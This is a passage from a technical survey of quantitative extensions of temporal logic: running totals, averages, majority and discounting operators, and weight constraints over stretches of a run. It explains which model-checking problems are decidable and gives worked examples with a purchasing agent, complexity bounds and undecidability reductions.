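| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 1 | request | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | none | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | grant | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | request | 3 | 2 | 3/2 | −3 |
| 5 | none | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 6 | none | 5 | 2 | 5/2 | −1 |
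| 7 | none | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | grant | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The last column is an ordinary running total that adds 1 for each waiting step and subtracts 3 for each new request. The average is at most 3 exactly when this total is at most 0. One more step of waiting would push the average above 3.

To handle controlled accumulation in general, the procedure runs a deterministic automaton for each pattern alongside the system, so that the states of the combined structure show which patterns match. It then turns the comparison against a constant into a condition on one new running total.

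The requirement AG(cAvg ≤ 3) also includes waits still in progress, and each new request temporarily lowers the average, as at step 4. To restrict the requirement to completed waits, we can test the average only at grants, using AG(grant → cAvg ≤ 3).

The variable v can give some transactions more weight than others, and u can be a cost instead of a number of steps. For the purchasing agent, net spending per purchase is cAvg with u = spend and v = 1, where the pattern r₁ matches every history and r₂ matches those ending in buy. After three purchases and one refund, this average is 7/3. Controlled accumulation always counts from the beginning of the run, unlike the logics that sum over chosen stretches.

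Formulas may compare a controlled average only with a constant. Boker and colleagues show that model checking would be undecidable if formulas could also compare two controlled averages, as in "the average wait for large orders is at most the average wait for small ones". The equation Sum(z)/Sum(x) = Sum(y) means that z's total is the product of the totals of x and y, so the logic could express multiplication as well as addition. No algorithm can decide all statements about natural numbers that use both. Comparing two ordinary averages does not make model checking undecidable.

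### The cost of checking

The original upper bound on running time was roughly quadruply exponential in the size of the structure, or 2^(2^(2^(2^n))). The list of edge sets can make the Presburger formula exponentially long, and the best known algorithm for deciding such formulas takes triply exponential time. Boker and colleagues left the lower bound open in 2011.

Their journal version largely closed the gap. The shorter path formula removes one exponential. For a structure with n edges and a formula of length l with EF operators nested d deep, the running time is at most

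2^(2^((n·l)^O(d))).

This is triply exponential in general and doubly exponential if the nesting depth is fixed.

For the lower bound, Boker and colleagues translate in the opposite direction, from Presburger arithmetic into the EF logic. Each variable x becomes a state with an edge to itself, and each visit to that state adds 1 to the total Sum(x). "There is an x" becomes "some run stops visiting this state at a point where the rest of the formula holds". For example, "there is an x with x + x = 6" becomes EF(done and 2·Sum(x) = 6), which is true because a run can visit the state three times.

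Checking the EF logic with sums is therefore as hard as deciding Presburger arithmetic. It is 2NEXPTIME-hard, so any algorithm for the whole logic needs at least doubly exponential time on some inputs, even on an idealised machine that can guess.

The requirements people are likely to write take much less computation to check. If a requirement has the form AG followed by comparisons of totals, a violation is a single set of edge counts, and looking for one is a problem in NP (a correct guess can be verified in polynomial time). If each comparison can be checked separately, as in the example with the 0.95 average, checking takes polynomial time. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds either the lowest total that any path can reach or a loop that lowers the total indefinitely. Checking for a total of exactly 7 is harder in general because, with large numbers written in binary, such questions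 include the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

There seems to be no dedicated tool for the EF logic with sums as of late 2026. Existing SMT solvers such as Z3 could still check many formulas, since they accept linear arithmetic over the integers. *Ramsey Quantifiers in Linear Arithmetics* (Bergsträsser, Ganardi and colleagues, 2023) describes such solvers as able to handle practical industrial problems when the formula contains no "for all". A requirement with a single AG and no other temporal operator leads to a formula of this kind.

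### Eventually always and always eventually

Boker and colleagues left open, in 2011 and again in 2014, whether the logic stays decidable with EGF φ (some run satisfies φ infinitely often) or EFG φ (some run satisfies φ at every step from some point on). No paper seems to have answered the question for this logic by name, but results on counter machines imply that model checking stays decidable with EGF and becomes undecidable with EFG.

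If a run satisfies φ infinitely often, it passes through an endless chain of situations, each consisting of a state and the current totals, in which φ holds and each situation is reachable from the one before. The path formula expresses this reachability relation in Presburger arithmetic. Dang and Ibarra, in *The Existence of ω-Chains for Transitive Mixed Linear Relations and Its Applications*, proved that an algorithm can decide whether such a relation has an endless chain.

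Nested formulas also need a Presburger formula for the situations in which EGF φ is true. If the chain returns to the same situation, the run can repeat a loop, which the path formula can already express. Otherwise the chain contains infinitely many different situations. Bergsträsser and colleagues showed how to express that such a chain exists without mentioning infinite sequences. For integers, it is enough to find a starting point a and a step d such that some of the points a + d, a + 2d, a + 3d and so on form a chain. If the original formula contains only "there is" quantifiers, the translation takes polynomial time and the new formula is only linearly longer. They also built a prototype and report encouraging results on small benchmarks.

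Dang and Ibarra's theorem covers several conditions that must each hold infinitely often on the same run. It therefore applies to the requirement from the first section, GF buy → FG(Sum(spend) > 10), which fails exactly when some run buys infinitely often and its total is at most 10 infinitely often. An algorithm can decide every requirement of this form, even though LTL with running totals as a whole is undecidable. Dang and Ibarra also showed how to decide whether a total stays bounded on every run, where the bound may differ from run to run.

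The negative result for EFG goes back to *Liveness Verification of Reversal-bounded Multicounter Machines with a Free Counter* (2001), where Dang, Ibarra and San Pietro proved that "some run satisfies φ from some point on" is undecidable even for machines whose counters never switch between increasing and decreasing. Such counters can represent a running total if one records all additions and another all subtractions. However, these machines can also compare counters with constants, which a weighted structure cannot do by itself.

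A variant of the earlier reduction closes this gap. The difficulty is that EFG φ permits wrong moves during a finite initial part of the run, so a run could cheat first and behave correctly afterwards. The solution is to make the run start its simulation over and over:

1. The run first raises a total N as high as it likes.
2. It simulates a two-counter machine from empty counters and counts the steps in another total, T.
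3. Whenever the machine halts, the run empties all counters except N, and starts the simulation again.

Let φ require that the first phase is over, that every zero test has the right outcome, and that T ≤ N. If the machine halts, a run with a large enough N satisfies φ at every point after the first phase. Conversely, suppose a run satisfies φ from some point on. The simulation in progress at that point may contain errors, but it must end because T cannot exceed N. The next simulation starts from empty counters, makes no errors and must also end, so the machine halts. An algorithm for EFG would therefore solve the halting problem.

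Negation turns these results into results about all runs:

| Requirement | Formula | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| On every run, net spending eventually stays within 10 for good | AFG(Sum(spend) ≤ 10) | decidable, like all formulas AFG φ |
| On every run, two ledgers x and y are both balanced again and again | AGF(Sum(x) = 0 and Sum(y) = 0) | no algorithm covers all formulas AGF φ |

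## Averages and majorities as temporal operators

Suppose an agent should keep working until a job is done. If it idles for one step out of a thousand, the LTL formula "working U done" is false, just as it is for an agent that never works. An "until" that averages would give the first agent 0.999 and the second 0. *Averaging in LTL* (Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel, 2014) defines a logic with such an operator, average-LTL, and proves that the usual questions about it are undecidable.

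An averaging operator can start at any step of the run, unlike a running average. It can also average the values of a whole formula, even one that contains averages.

### Values instead of true and false

In average-LTL, a label has a rational value from 0 (false) to 1 (true) in each state. The value of a formula on a run depends on the values of its parts:

- "not p" has the value 1 minus the value of p. Negation may only stand directly before a label.
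- "φ and ψ" takes the smaller of the two values, and "φ or ψ" the larger.
- X φ takes the value of φ at the next step.
- G φ takes the greatest lower bound of the values of φ from now on.
- φ U ψ looks at every step i from now on and takes the smallest number among the value of ψ at step i and the values of φ at all steps before i. The least upper bound of these results is the value of the formula.
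- φ Ũ ψ, the "average until", does the same with the average of φ before step i in place of its smallest value.
- G̃ φ is the long-run average of φ, taken as a lim inf.

If φⱼ and ψⱼ are the values of φ and ψ at step j, counted from the current step, the value of φ Ũ ψ is

sup over i of min(ψᵢ, (φ₀ + … + φᵢ₋₁)/i).

For i = 0 there is nothing to average, and only ψ₀ counts.

Bouyer and colleagues illustrate the operators with machines that work through a list of jobs. Let "load" be the share of machines in use at each step, and let "stop" become true when all jobs are finished. Then load Ũ stop is the average load over the schedule, while load U stop is the lowest load at any step.

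The value of a structure is the least upper bound of the formula's values over all its runs. It describes how well the best runs do, and there may be no best run. Take a structure whose runs begin with the states a and b, stay in c for k steps, and then alternate between b and c for ever. (A run may also stay in c for ever.) The formula c Ũ b measures the share of steps spent in c before some visit to b. When k is at least 3, the share is highest at the second visit to b. By then k + 2 steps have passed, k of them in c:

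| k | Run | Value of c Ũ b |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a b c c c b c b c … | 3/5 |
| 8 | a b, eight times c, b c b c … | 8/10 |
| 98 | a b, 98 times c, b c b c … | 98/100 |

The values k/(k + 2) approach 1, so the structure has the value 1. No run has this value, because the opening a and b keep every run's average below 1. The example depends on each run having only one long stretch of c. If a run could return to c for longer and longer stretches, its averages would approach 1, and the run itself would have the value 1.

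Two problems that coincide in ordinary LTL therefore differ here. The existence problem is to decide whether some run's value is at least a given threshold, and the value problem is to decide whether the structure's value is. For a threshold of 1, the answer in this example is no for the existence problem but yes for the value problem.

### Equal counters and the fraction 1/2

Bouyer and colleagues proved both problems undecidable for each of the comparisons <, ≤, =, ≥ and > with the threshold 1/2. The proofs use only true-or-false labels and can be adapted to any other rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

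Like the reduction for running totals, the proof for the existence problem starts from two-counter machines. Average-LTL has no running total that could serve as a counter, so the run represents each counter value as a row of that many labels. If the machine is at line q with the counters at 2 and 1, the run contains the block q x x y. The structure generates all sequences of blocks that follow the lines of the program, whatever the counter values, so the formula has to detect wrong values.

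Take a command that leaves both counters unchanged. Let one block contain m times x and n times y, and the next block m′ times x and n′ times y. Together they have T = 2 + m + n + m′ + n′ steps. The formula measures four shares of this stretch:

(1 + m + n)/T, (1 + m + n′)/T, (1 + m′ + n)/T and (1 + m′ + n′)/T.

The outer two add up to 1, and so do the inner two. The smallest of the four is therefore at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if all four do. That happens exactly when m = m′ and n = n′:

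| Block | Next block | Shares | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| q x x y | r x x y | 4/8, 4/8, 4/8, 4/8 | 1/2 |
| q x x y | r x x x y | 4/9, 4/9, 5/9, 5/9 | 4/9 |

An average-until operator can compute each share. Its left side is true at the steps to be counted, and its right side is true at the start of the third block. Joining the four formulas with "and" gives the smallest share. The labels also carry a block number, which separates the x's of one block from those of the next and resets to 0 after a fixed number of blocks.

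An average until takes the best average over all matching steps, so it may skip the third block and use a later one with a suitable label. A later stretch with a better average can therefore hide a wrong counter value. Bouyer and colleagues deal with this by requiring the machine to halt, after which the run repeats the symbol # for ever. The last command has no later blocks that could hide an error in it, and an argument working backwards from there covers the rest of the run. The formula has the value 0 on a run that never halts, exactly 1/2 on a run that halts without errors, and less than 1/2 on a run that halts after an error. The machine therefore halts exactly when some run has the value 1/2.

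### Errors that become too small to see

This argument doesn't settle the value problem, because an error in a large counter barely lowers the value. If x wrongly goes from 1000 to 1001 while y is 0, the smallest share is 1001/2003, or about 0.4998. The structure for a machine that never halts may have runs that simulate the machine correctly for a long time, make one error and then halt. If such errors can happen at larger and larger counter values, the structure has the value 1/2, the same as for a machine that halts.

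Bouyer and colleagues could not find a formula that separates the two cases directly. They proved instead that if the structure's value is 1/2 and no run reaches it, the machine's correct computation goes on for ever. Runs with values close to 1/2 must make their first error in a very large block. Up to that point they agree with the correct computation, which must therefore contain blocks of any size. (For this proof, the block numbers may repeat only after at least 927 blocks.)

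The rest is a diagonal argument, like Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program H could always decide whether the value is 1/2.

1. For any program B, build a two-counter machine that carries out B's computation on B's own text and ends, if at all, in "accept" or "reject". Let the formula require the machine to reach "accept" without errors.
2. Let C be a program that takes B as input and runs H on the resulting structure and formula. C rejects if the value is 1/2 and accepts otherwise. It always stops, because H does.
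3. Run C on its own text. If C accepts, the correct run reaches "accept" and has the value 1/2. But then H detects this value, and C rejects.
4. If C rejects, the value is 1/2, but no run reaches it because the correct computation does not accept. The computation must then go on for ever, although C always stops.

Both outcomes are impossible, so H cannot exist.

Approximation, as Bouyer and colleagues define it, is also undecidable. Given a number c and a margin ε, the problem is to decide whether some run's value, or the structure's value, lies strictly between c − ε and c + ε. With a slightly different formula, a correct halting run has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, and all other runs have values of at most 1/2. Deciding whether some run's value lies within 1/8 of 5/8 would therefore solve the halting problem. However, this definition requires a correct answer even when the value is at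 or very near an endpoint of the interval. A program that only has to return some number within ε of the structure's value has an easier task, and this reduction does not directly rule out such a program.

### Frequency LTL and a gap in its proof

An earlier logic, frequency LTL, kept true-or-false formulas and relaxed only the "until" operator U, by attaching a fraction c to it. Bollig, Decker and Leucker introduced this logic in 2012. The formula φ U^c ψ is true if ψ holds at some later step and φ holds in at least a fraction c of the steps before that step, which need not be the first at which ψ holds. Bouyer and colleagues give the example of the sequence a b b c a a a c, which satisfies a U^(1/2) c. Only 1/3 of the steps before the first c are a, but 4/7 of the steps before the second c are.

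The 2012 paper presented a proof that satisfiability is undecidable for this logic. Bouyer and colleagues found a gap in it. To force equal numbers of x and y before a marker m, the proof combined two conditions, "x in at least half of the steps before m" and "y in at least half of the steps before m". If both refer to the same m, each label must fill exactly half of the steps. But they can refer to different ones. In the sequence

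x x y m x y y y y m

x fills 2/3 of the steps before the first m, and y fills 5/9 of the steps before the second. Both conditions are true, although the first stretch contains two x's and only one y. Bouyer and colleagues explain that one can repair the proof by considering only runs that end in an endlessly repeated marker, as in their own reduction.

Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020), in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, noted that no one had published a corrected version, and gave a new proof for a logic with weaker operators. Their operators count backwards from the current step to the start, so any two conditions at the same step must refer to the same stretch.

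### At least half of the past

Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn use formulas that describe finite runs with the temporal operators F and G, but without "next" or "until". They add the past-majority operator PM φ, which is true at a step if φ held in at least half of the steps before it. The resulting formulas can express the requirement that whenever one process fails to enter a critical section (a part of a program that only one process may run at a time), the other process has been there at least half of the time.

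If PM φ and PM(not φ) are both true, φ held in exactly half of the earlier steps. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn write this as Half φ. With steps numbered from 0, Half φ can be true only at even steps.

In the reduction for running totals, the weighted structure kept the program's moves in order. Satisfiability has no given structure, so the formula itself must enforce this order. Without "next", it cannot refer directly to the following step. The proof solves this problem in three stages.

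**Alternating words.** Two labels, "white" and "shadow", must take turns. The formula requires that

- the run starts with white;
- every step is either white or shadow, but not both;
- every white step has a shadow somewhere after it;
- a step is white exactly when Half(white) is true there.

Half(white) is false at odd steps, so every odd step is a shadow. At an even step, if the labels have alternated so far, exactly half of the earlier steps are white, so the step must be white. A shadow must follow every white step, so the run ends with a shadow, and white steps and shadows form complete pairs.

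**Copying a label.** Suppose some white steps carry the label "down". The formula must make the next step, the shadow, carry a copy called down′ exactly when the white step carries down. To do this, it requires that down and down′ have occurred equally often so far at every white step. If the counts are equal at one white step and again at the next, the first white step and its shadow must have added the same amount to both counts, so the pair has either both labels or neither.

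The Half operator can express this equality. Before a white step with number p there are p/2 shadows. If down′ has occurred d′ times, then p/2 − d′ shadows lack it. The formula

Half((white and down) or (shadow and not down′))

therefore means d + p/2 − d′ = p/2, where d is the number of times down has occurred. This is the same as d = d′. No white step follows the last pair, so it needs a separate condition. The formula can identify the last step, because it is the only one from which G(shadow) is true.

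**Zero tests.** Let white steps with the label "up" raise a counter and those with "down" lower it. The counter is zero when both labels have occurred equally often. Both labels are on white steps, so the formula uses the copies of down instead:

Half((white and up) or (shadow and not down′)).

Here is a run that raises a counter twice and then lowers it twice:

| White step | Label | Earlier steps with up | Earlier shadows without down′ | Sum | Half of the step number | Counter is zero |
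|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| 4 | down | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | no |
| 6 | down | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | no |
| 8 | none | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | yes |

Each white step stands for one move of the machine. Its labels give the program state before and after the move, the changes to the two counters, and whether each counter is zero or positive. The formula requires the zero labels to agree with the test above.

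The formula also uses counting to ensure that the machine leaves each state it enters in the following move. For every state other than the initial one, it requires at each white step that the machine either leaves that state now or has so far entered and left it equally often. If the machine entered one state and continued from another, the entry and exit counts for the first state would differ at the next white step.

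The complete formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine reaches a given state, so satisfiability is undecidable. Model checking is undecidable too, because a structure can generate every possible sequence of labels. Both problems remain undecidable if an operator for "this label is among the most frequent so far" replaces PM.

### Discounting

Averages give early and late steps the same weight, whereas discounting gives later steps less. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) adds an "until" operator whose value decreases as the wait gets longer. A discounting function η assigns to each delay i a number η(i) between 0 and 1, is strictly decreasing and tends to 0. With η(i) = (1/2)^i, for example, the discounted "eventually" formula F_η(confirmed) has the value 1 if a confirmation comes at once, 1/2 if it comes after one step and 1/8 after three.

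In general, φ U_η ψ has the value

sup over i of min(η(i)·ψᵢ, η(0)·φ₀, …, η(i−1)·φᵢ₋₁).

Unlike discounted-sum automata, which add up discounted values, the operator selects one of them. The ordinary "until" remains available. The value of a structure is now the greatest lower bound of the values of its runs, so it describes the worst case.

Almagor and colleagues showed how to decide whether a structure's value reaches a given threshold. Suppose we want to check whether F_η(confirmed) is greater than 1/10 on a run. If there is no confirmation at the current step, the value from the next step on must be greater than 1/5, because it will be halved. If there is still no confirmation, the required value rises to 2/5, then to 4/5 and then to 8/5, which is impossible. The confirmation must therefore come at one of steps 0 to 3. An automaton needs only finitely many states for this, one for each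 required value. In a formula such as G(ordered → F_η(confirmed)), the same four-step check starts at each order.

The procedure handles a threshold of 0 separately, because the countdown would never end. In that case, it replaces the discounted formula with an ordinary LTL formula that gives the right answer on every run that eventually repeats a loop forever. This is enough, because an automaton that accepts at least one run also accepts one of this kind. For exponential discounting with rational factors, the whole procedure runs in polynomial space, as for ordinary LTL.

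The problem becomes undecidable if formulas may also contain φ ⊕ ψ, the plain average of two values. This average doesn't extend over time at all, but it can compare two discounted delays. Take a run that begins with i times a and j times b, and then repeats # for ever. The formula A = a U_η (not a) has the value η(i), and B = a U (b U_η (not b)) has the value η(j). Now consider

(A ⊕ not B) and (not A ⊕ B).

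Its value is the smaller of (η(i) + 1 − η(j))/2 and (η(j) + 1 − η(i))/2, which is

1/2 − |η(i) − η(j)|/2.

Because η is strictly decreasing, this equals 1/2 exactly when i = j. With η(i) = (1/2)^i, rows of length 2 and 3 give 7/16, while rows of length 10 and 11 give 1/2 − 1/4096. So the formula can again compare counters that a run writes out as rows of labels. Almagor and colleagues used it to prove that validity (whether a formula exceeds a threshold on every run) is undecidable, even with a single discounting function.

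Model checking again required more work, because errors in large counters produce values arbitrarily close to 1/2. Bouyer and colleagues pointed out that the original proof did not account for this, and Almagor and colleagues corrected it by adding a formula whose value shows how large the counters become. If the machine halts, its counters stay bounded, and this formula keeps the combined value away from 1/2. If it doesn't halt, runs with later and later errors bring the combined value down to 1/2.

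By contrast, Almagor and colleagues note that an earlier version of CTL with both discounting and weighted averages can be model-checked in polynomial time.

### Percentages and averages that remain decidable

Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn also found a decidable logic with percentages. It contains all of LTL, and conditions of the form

F(ψ and "φ held in less than 20% of the earlier steps").

Here ψ and φ are LTL formulas, and any comparison and percentage can replace "less than 20%". One can combine such conditions with "and" and "or", but cannot negate them, nest them or put them under G.

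Each condition then concerns a single step of the run. An automaton can guess this step, mark the b steps before it, and separately mark the s steps among them at which φ holds. The condition becomes the inequality 100·s < 20·b. As with the edge counts in the previous section, only the counts matter, not the order of the steps. A finite automaton with linear inequalities on how often each letter occurs is called a Parikh automaton, and an algorithm can decide whether it accepts at least one word. The resulting procedure runs in nondeterministic exponential time. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn conjecture that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

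Some useful requirements can be checked despite the ban on negation, because model checking searches for a run that violates the requirement. Suppose that whenever the agent issues a refund, at most 25% of its earlier steps may have been errors. A violating run satisfies F(refund and "error held in more than 25% of the earlier steps"), which the logic allows. The formula can also include any LTL assumption, such as "the merchant confirms every order". But as with running totals, percentages are harder to handle in assumptions than in limits. If an assumption requires a percentage to hold at every step, the formula for a violation contains a percentage under G, and the procedure no longer applies.

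Restricting the system can also make model checking decidable. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn note that this is the case for the Half operator on flat structures, in which no state lies on more than one loop. The purchasing agent is not flat, since its idle state lies on three loops.

Without discounting, requirements that average the values of formulas can still be checked automatically. In *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2016) studied LTL with arbitrary functions on values between 0 and 1. One of their examples gives weight 3/4 to a grant immediately after a request and weight 1/4 to a grant one step later. A run has value 1 if every request gets both grants, 3/4 if every request gets only the first, and 1/4 if every request gets only the second.

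A formula of length n in this logic has at most 2^n possible values. True-or-false labels have two values, a function can only combine the finitely many values of its inputs, and the ordinary temporal operators select one of the existing values. (An average until can create a new fraction for every length of the stretch it averages over.) A finite automaton can therefore track the value of each part of the formula. Model checking stays in PSPACE, provided the functions are computable in polynomial space.

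Some of these functions also remain decidable when combined with discounting. For example, multiplying a formula's value by a constant lets a user give one part of a requirement less weight than another, but does not make it possible to compare two delays.

Even with both discounting and averages, one can search for good runs. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, gave an algorithm that takes a structure, a formula and a margin ε, and finds a run whose value is within ε of the best possible. A typical use is a compromise between two aims, such as

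F_η(delivered) ⊕ G_η(not error),

which rewards an early delivery and a late first error equally. The algorithm works because discounted events beyond a certain delay can change the value by less than the margin. It never has to decide whether a value is exactly 1/2, which is the question that the undecidability proofs depend on. Nakagawa and Hasuo also built a prototype, and their experiments suggest that the average operator adds substantially to the computing time.

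## Totals over windows and other stretches of a run

Many limits concern only part of a run, such as the errors in the last ten steps or the fees between an order and its delivery. *Weight Monitoring with Linear Temporal Logic* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2014) adds such limits to LTL. A finite automaton picks out stretches of the run, and a constraint applies to the total weight along each one. If the stretches have bounded length, model checking is as hard as for plain LTL. If they can have any length, model checking is undecidable, unless the weights are never negative and each constraint concerns a single weight.

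### How the logic describes a stretch

A stretch is a sequence of consecutive steps. The automaton A reads the labels along it and accepts or rejects it. Two kinds of assertion can then appear wherever a label could:

- some stretch that begins at the current step, and that A accepts, meets the constraint;
- some stretch that ends at the current step, and that A accepts, meets the constraint.

A constraint compares sums of weights with constants, as in "errors > 5" or "utility − 2 · energy > 0". "Every accepted stretch meets the constraint" is the negation of "some accepted stretch breaks it".

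In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, a component that has produced more than five errors in the last ten rounds of a protocol must receive no load until its replacement is complete:

G("errors > 5 over the last ten rounds" → "load = 0 on every stretch from here that A accepts").

Here A should accept every stretch on which the replacement is still unfinished. If it accepted only stretches that end with a completed replacement, the load would have no limit during a replacement that never finished.

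Another example is a load-balancing requirement that the loads of two subsystems differ by at most c on every stretch of a certain kind. One assertion can also contain another, as in "some initialisation uses less than a given amount of energy, and a working phase after it produces at least a given utility".

Rolling windows are stretches of one fixed length. Only one such window can end at each step, so "some window" and "every window" mean the same thing except at the start of a run, before a full window exists. There, "some window of ten steps that ends here meets the constraint" is false, but the same statement with "every" is true.

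### Stretches of bounded length

Suppose the purchasing agent may spend at most 5 over any three consecutive steps. A checker needs the totals of all stretches that are still in progress. On the run from the first section, they develop like this:

| Step | State | Stretch that began now | Stretch that began one step ago | Stretch that began two steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | idle | 0 | – | – |
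| 1 | buy | 3 | 3 | – |
| 2 | refund | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | idle | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | buy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | idle | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At each step, the checker moves each stretch one column to the right and adds the current spend to its total. When a stretch reaches the last column, it is complete, and the checker compares its total with the limit of 5. This run stays within the limit, but the sequence buy, idle, buy would exceed it with a total of 6.

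Each row depends only on the previous row and the new state, and only finitely many rows are possible. A larger structure can therefore record the row along with the agent's state, as with a fixed horizon.

Baier and colleagues do the same for any automaton that accepts only stretches up to a fixed length. Each unfinished stretch has a slot that stores the automaton's current state and the weight so far. At every step, the construction updates all slots, frees those whose stretch cannot continue and starts a new stretch in the first free slot. An assertion about a stretch then becomes a plain LTL formula, which holds when, for some slot, a stretch starts there now and the slot stays in use until the automaton accepts with a weight that meets the constraint.

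In general, the size of the larger structure grows exponentially with the length of the stretches. To count the errors in the last ten steps, a checker may need to store all ten error flags so that it can subtract each error when it leaves the window. Ten flags have 2^10 = 1024 combinations, and the flags for a window of 100 steps have 2^100, or about 10^30.

But the checker can generate states as it needs them, without storing the whole structure, so model checking remains PSPACE-complete, as for plain LTL. Baier and colleagues also consider Markov decision processes, in which the system chooses an action and fixed probabilities determine the next state. Deciding whether the system can meet a requirement with probability 1, for example, is 2EXPTIME-complete, as for plain LTL, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

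Exact totals are hard to check here too, even in a single window. If an agent can accept or decline each of k offers, one per step, deciding whether it can spend exactly c is again the subset-sum problem. With offers priced at 4, 7 and 9, it can spend exactly 13 but not 12.

Constraints on bounded stretches may multiply totals, because the checker only has to evaluate them on finitely many known values. But in the EF logic, model checking is undecidable if comparisons can express multiplication.

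### Stretches of any length

A running total is the weight of a stretch from the start of the run, and LTL with running totals is already undecidable. Baier and colleagues proved a stronger result for formulas that have no temporal operators and only combine assertions of the form "some stretch from the start to a state labelled φ meets the constraint" using "and", "or" and "not". No algorithm can decide in all cases whether a structure has a run that satisfies such a formula.

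The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Its input is a list of pairs of words, for example

1. (a, ab)
2. (ba, a)

The problem is to find a sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, whose left-hand words spell the same text as their right-hand words. Here the sequence 1, 2 is a solution, because a·ba and ab·a both spell aba.

Baier and colleagues build a structure that generates a text letter by letter and simultaneously divides it in two ways, into left-hand words and into right-hand words. In the example, the divisions are a|ba and ab|a. Both sides form the same text by construction, so the only remaining check is whether they use the same sequence of pairs.

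For this, the structure stores each sequence as a number. With k pairs, numbered from 1 to k, the pairs become digits in base k + 1. If k = 2, for example, the sequence 1, 2 becomes 1 + 2·3 = 7. (Baier and colleagues number the pairs from 0 and use base k, but a sequence that ends in 0 then has the same number as the sequence without that 0.) Let U be the number for the left-hand words and V the number for the right-hand words. The formula requires U = V at the end of the text.

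To add a digit i to U, the run has to increase U by i·P, where P is the current power of the base, and then multiply P by the base. A single move can only add a fixed amount. The run therefore goes round a series of loops, and the formula checks on leaving each loop that the number of rounds was right. A helper total C keeps count. This is how the run adds the digit 2, starting from U = 1, P = 3 and C = 0:

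| Effect of one round | Rounds | C | P | U | Test on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C + 1, U + 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | C = P |
| C − 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | C = 0 |
| C + 1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | C = 3·P |
| P − 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 7 | P = 0 |
| C − 1, P + 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 7 | C = 0 |

V has its own P and C, so there are six totals. The complete formula requires that U = V on some stretch from the start to the end of the text, and that every stretch from the start to the exit of a loop passes that loop's test. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it writes out a solution.

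### Where "always" comes back in

Baier and colleagues call this result surprising, because the EF logic also combines "eventually" with totals and is decidable. The position of the negation explains the difference. On a single run, "some stretch from the start to a loop exit fails the test" means F(exit and not test). Its negation is G(exit → test), so the formula expresses "always" without using any temporal operators.

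| Formula | Meaning | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| not E F(exit and not test) | no run ever fails the test | decidable |
| E not F(exit and not test) | some run never fails the test | undecidable in general |

The EF logic allows negation only outside "some run", which gives AG(exit → test) in the first row. In the second row, negation is inside "some run", which gives EG(exit → test). The Post correspondence formula also requires the same run to reach the end of the text with U = V. The EF logic cannot express this combination because each EF may choose a different run.

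A common kind of requirement is still easy to check, namely that every stretch of a run that A accepts has a weight of at most c. For example, net spending between an order and its confirmation must never exceed 20. Baier and colleagues combine the system's graph with the automaton, then use the shortest-path method from the previous sections to find the highest weight of an accepted stretch. This takes polynomial time for a single weight, even if the weight can be negative and the stretches arbitrarily long.

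### Counters that stop at a maximum

Suppose a formula compares the total fees charged between an order and its delivery with 40 and with 100. Fees are never negative, so once the total exceeds 100, it stays above 100, and every comparison in the formula gives the same result for 101 as for 5000. If fees are whole numbers, a checker needs only the values 0 to 100 and "over 100".

This keeps each total finite, but the number of unfinished stretches can still grow. For example, an agent may have placed 500 orders and received none of them. Baier and colleagues merge unfinished stretches that have the same automaton state and the same recorded total. These stretches will behave identically from then on, so they can share a slot. With 102 possible totals and an automaton with n states, about 102·n slots are enough. The rewritten LTL formula has to track a stretch from slot to slot when it merges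 with others.

With these changes, model checking is decidable for stretches of any length, provided that

- no weight is ever negative, and
- each comparison concerns only one weight.

If refunds could reduce the total fees, the total might fall from 120 to 80, but a counter that had stopped at "over 100" would not record the drop.

Counters with a maximum value can also fail when a formula compares two weights. Suppose the formula requires that an agent's spending equal its refunds. Totals of 1000 and 1000 meet this condition and totals of 1000 and 1001 do not, but two counters that stop at 100 would both read 100 in either case. No other maximum would work, because both totals can grow past it while the difference between them stays small.

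Baier and colleagues use this observation to prove undecidability. They split each weight v into two nonnegative weights, v⁺ for increases and v⁻ for decreases. A change of +3 becomes v⁺ = 3 and v⁻ = 0, and a change of −2 becomes v⁺ = 0 and v⁻ = 2. The test Sum(v) = 0 becomes Sum(v⁺) = Sum(v⁻), so the Post correspondence reduction works without negative weights.

Their results for weighted structures are:

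| Stretches | Any weights and linear comparisons | No negative weights, one weight per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| bounded length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| any length | undecidable | decidable |

If the system has only one weight and it is never negative, both conditions hold automatically.

### Windows in games

Chatterjee, Doyen and two colleagues (2013) had already studied fixed windows in games against an environment, in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*. A window opens at every step and closes as soon as the average since then reaches a threshold. The agent wins if, from some point on, every window closes within ℓ steps. As with running averages, subtracting the threshold from all weights turns the condition for closing a window into a total of at least 0.

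This is stricter than a limit on the long-run average. Suppose the agent lends 1 unit, the merchant waits as long as it likes before repaying, and the agent then lends again. The total is always −1 or 0, so the long-run average is 0. But if the merchant waits one step before the first repayment, two before the second and so on, then for every fixed ℓ, some window stays open for more than ℓ steps.

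For a given ℓ, an algorithm can work out the winner step by step. Let B_i(s) be the highest total that the agent can be sure to reach at some point in the next i steps from state s. With B_0 = 0 for every state,

B_i(s) = best over moves from s to t of: weight of the move + max(0, B_{i−1}(t)).

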